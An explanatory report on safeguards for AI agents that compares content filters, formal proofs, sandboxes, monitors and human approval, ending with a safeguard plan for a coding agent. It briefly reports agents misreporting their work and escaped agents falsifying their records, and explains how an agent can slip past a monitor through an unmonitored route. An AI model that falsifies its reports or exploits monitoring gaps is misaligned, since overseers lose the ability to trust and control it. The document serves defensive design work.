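Persuasion is no easier, because a doctor who persuades a patient to take a medicine and a swindler who persuades the same patient to send money may use the same methods. Amer and colleagues have a theorem about messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but it assumes a recipient who carries out any program exactly, and they stress that it is "not a theorem about persuasion". Dangerous advice poses a similar problem, since a dose that is safe for one reader can kill another.

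Researchers have also applied formal methods directly to filters. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined three classifiers trained to detect toxic text. It tested whole regions of possible inputs instead of individual examples and found safety holes in all three classifiers. The method was good at exposing gaps, but it did not prove that any of the classifiers catches everything.

Software that can only allow or block actions cannot enforce some rules, even exact ones. Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Once the agent has made a payment, the software cannot recall it or make the agent send the confirmation.

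A broad interface leaves little to prove for a different reason. If an agent may run any shell command, one permitted action can read, delete or send whatever the operating system allows. A company can replace the shell with a few narrow tools, which makes the agent less useful, or use a sandbox to limit what the commands can reach. But developers usually test and audit sandboxes without proving them correct. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain extra privileges and went undetected for nearly a decade.

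### How the promises age

Better models can make a filter outdated, but developers can also use them to build better filters. Anthropic's self-assessment, for instance, flagged many more harmful conversations when larger models performed it. Defenders may still gain less than attackers, so a filter's error rate needs to be remeasured regularly.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regards this upkeep as permanent. In June 2026, NIST described a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends constant attack testing, continual updates, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The proof does not estimate that amount, so a developer still has to find out how much testing is enough.

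A theorem about an agent framework remains valid while the framework stays the same, but it may come to cover a smaller part of what the agent does, because companies tend to give more capable agents more tools. If a company adds ten unverified tools to a framework with ten verified ones, the theorem still holds but covers only half of the tools.

### What each costs to build and maintain

The total delay from checks that run alongside an agent grows with the number of actions it takes. McCann calculates that a check taking 10 milliseconds per action adds 10 seconds to a task of 1,000 actions, and each further check adds its own delay. In McCann's own system, code must request every outside effect through a single checkpoint. A typical run took 0.23 milliseconds with the checkpoint and 0.24 without it, so the delay was too small to measure.

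McCann's approach requires more work up front. Most existing agent frameworks mix calculation with outside effects, so their developers would have to rebuild them. McCann concedes that the stricter design may also slow down new projects.

Someone then has to turn the company's written policy into formal rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) argues that writing these rules by hand does not scale to real policies. On a test for medical agents, its automatic translations covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules had. The translations can still be wrong, and a proof checker cannot check whether a formal rule means what the policy's author intended. A person who understands both the rule and the policy has to compare them.

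Stronger proofs take more work. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that VeriGuard, a system that verifies its policy code, needs a formal contract for each policy and depends on a large proof tool. Rules also have to change after release. *VEPA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes new rules based on experience in use, but each rule takes effect only after verification. For a company, proof is worth the effort for rules that rarely change, such as which folder an agent may read, but not for a list of forbidden topics that somebody revises every week.

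### How failures come to light

Operators learn of a filter's false alarms quickly because users complain, but they may not learn of its misses until a monitor finds them or somebody gets hurt.

With verification, when a fault can be discovered depends on its kind. Moon and Varshney identify three kinds. If the program does not match its simplified version, the proof checker rejects the proof before release. The other two are an outside effect that bypasses the verified interface and a rule that omits something important. In both cases, the framework's own records may contain only permitted actions. The company can discover the failure only from other evidence, such as network logs or a customer's missing data.

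McCann argues that monitoring has a worse version of this problem. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, the chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The calculation assumes that each action has an independent 1% chance of escaping. In practice, a gap is usually a particular route, such as one unmonitored tool. An agent escapes whenever it uses that tool and is visible the rest of the time. Looking for unmonitored routes is therefore more useful than trying to raise the percentage of actions covered.

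Blocked actions need examination too. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports on a system that checks agents' tool calls with rules verified in the proof language Lean. The system did not carry out 1,702 calls. The rules blocked 1,613 of these, 17 were badly formed requests, and 72 failed because of faults in the adapter, the software that connects the parts. A company that counted every blocked call as a prevented violation would overlook those faults.

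### Dividing the work for a coding agent

Suppose a company's agent edits a billing program, runs its tests and can change the live database that customers depend on. Employees give it tasks in ordinary language. The table lists five risks and the safeguard the company should rely on most for each.

| Risk | Main safeguard | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside its folder | Proof | Sandbox |
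| Sending data to unapproved addresses | Proof | Filter on the contents of permitted messages |
| Deleting production records | Human approval | Proof that no deletion runs without approval; backups |
| Writing malware on request | Filter | Offline monitoring |
| Misreporting its own work | Monitor | Human review |

Software can check where a file is, and the folder rule needs no exceptions, so a proof suits it well. A classifier would add errors to a decision that requires no judgement. The company has to make sure that the rule follows shortcuts to the real file and that the agent has no other way to read files. If the agent needs a shell to run tests, those commands should run in a sandbox that contains only the project folder.

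Network addresses are equally easy to check. A proof can show that every connection the agent opens through the framework goes to an approved address. The rule should also name the permitted account, because Anthropic's Cowork once sent a user's files to an approved service but into a stranger's account. The proof doesn't cover what the agent sends, so a filter should check messages to approved recipients for passwords and customer data. The filter will miss some, but the data it misses can only reach recipients the company already trusts.

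Deleting production records requires a person, because the right answer depends on what the business wants. No general rule can distinguish an abandoned account from that of a customer who is away for a year. A proof can still guarantee that nobody skips the approval. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a suitable form for the rule:

for every object o: an irreversible action on o ⇒ someone approved it for o earlier

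Limiting each approval to a specific object prevents an agent with permission to delete one record from deleting another. The person should approve a fixed list of records instead of a search, since a search that matches 40 records at approval may match 4,000 an hour later. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, so the company using the agent should keep these requests rare and maintain backups in case someone approves the wrong one.

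Malware is different because the agent may write it without breaking any of these rules. The agent routinely writes files in its own folder, and the harm lies in what the code is for. A filter that reads the request together with the code has the best chance of recognising that purpose. It will sometimes be wrong, especially about security work, so the company should give its security staff separate, vetted access. Offline monitoring can look for employees who request a harmful program in parts over several days. A proof can guarantee that the agent never runs the finished code outside a sandbox, but an employee could still copy the file.

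No formal rule can require an agent to be honest about its work, but software can check many of the claims in its reports. If the agent reports that all 212 tests passed, a monitor can rerun them and find that three failed. The monitor should compare the report with records that the agent cannot alter, since some of OpenAI's escaped agents falsified parts of their records. A monitor is fast enough to do this because a false report usually does damage when somebody relies on it, and the company can hold back the new code until the check finishes. There is no record to compare with a claim such as "this design will be easy to maintain", so an engineer has to read the code.
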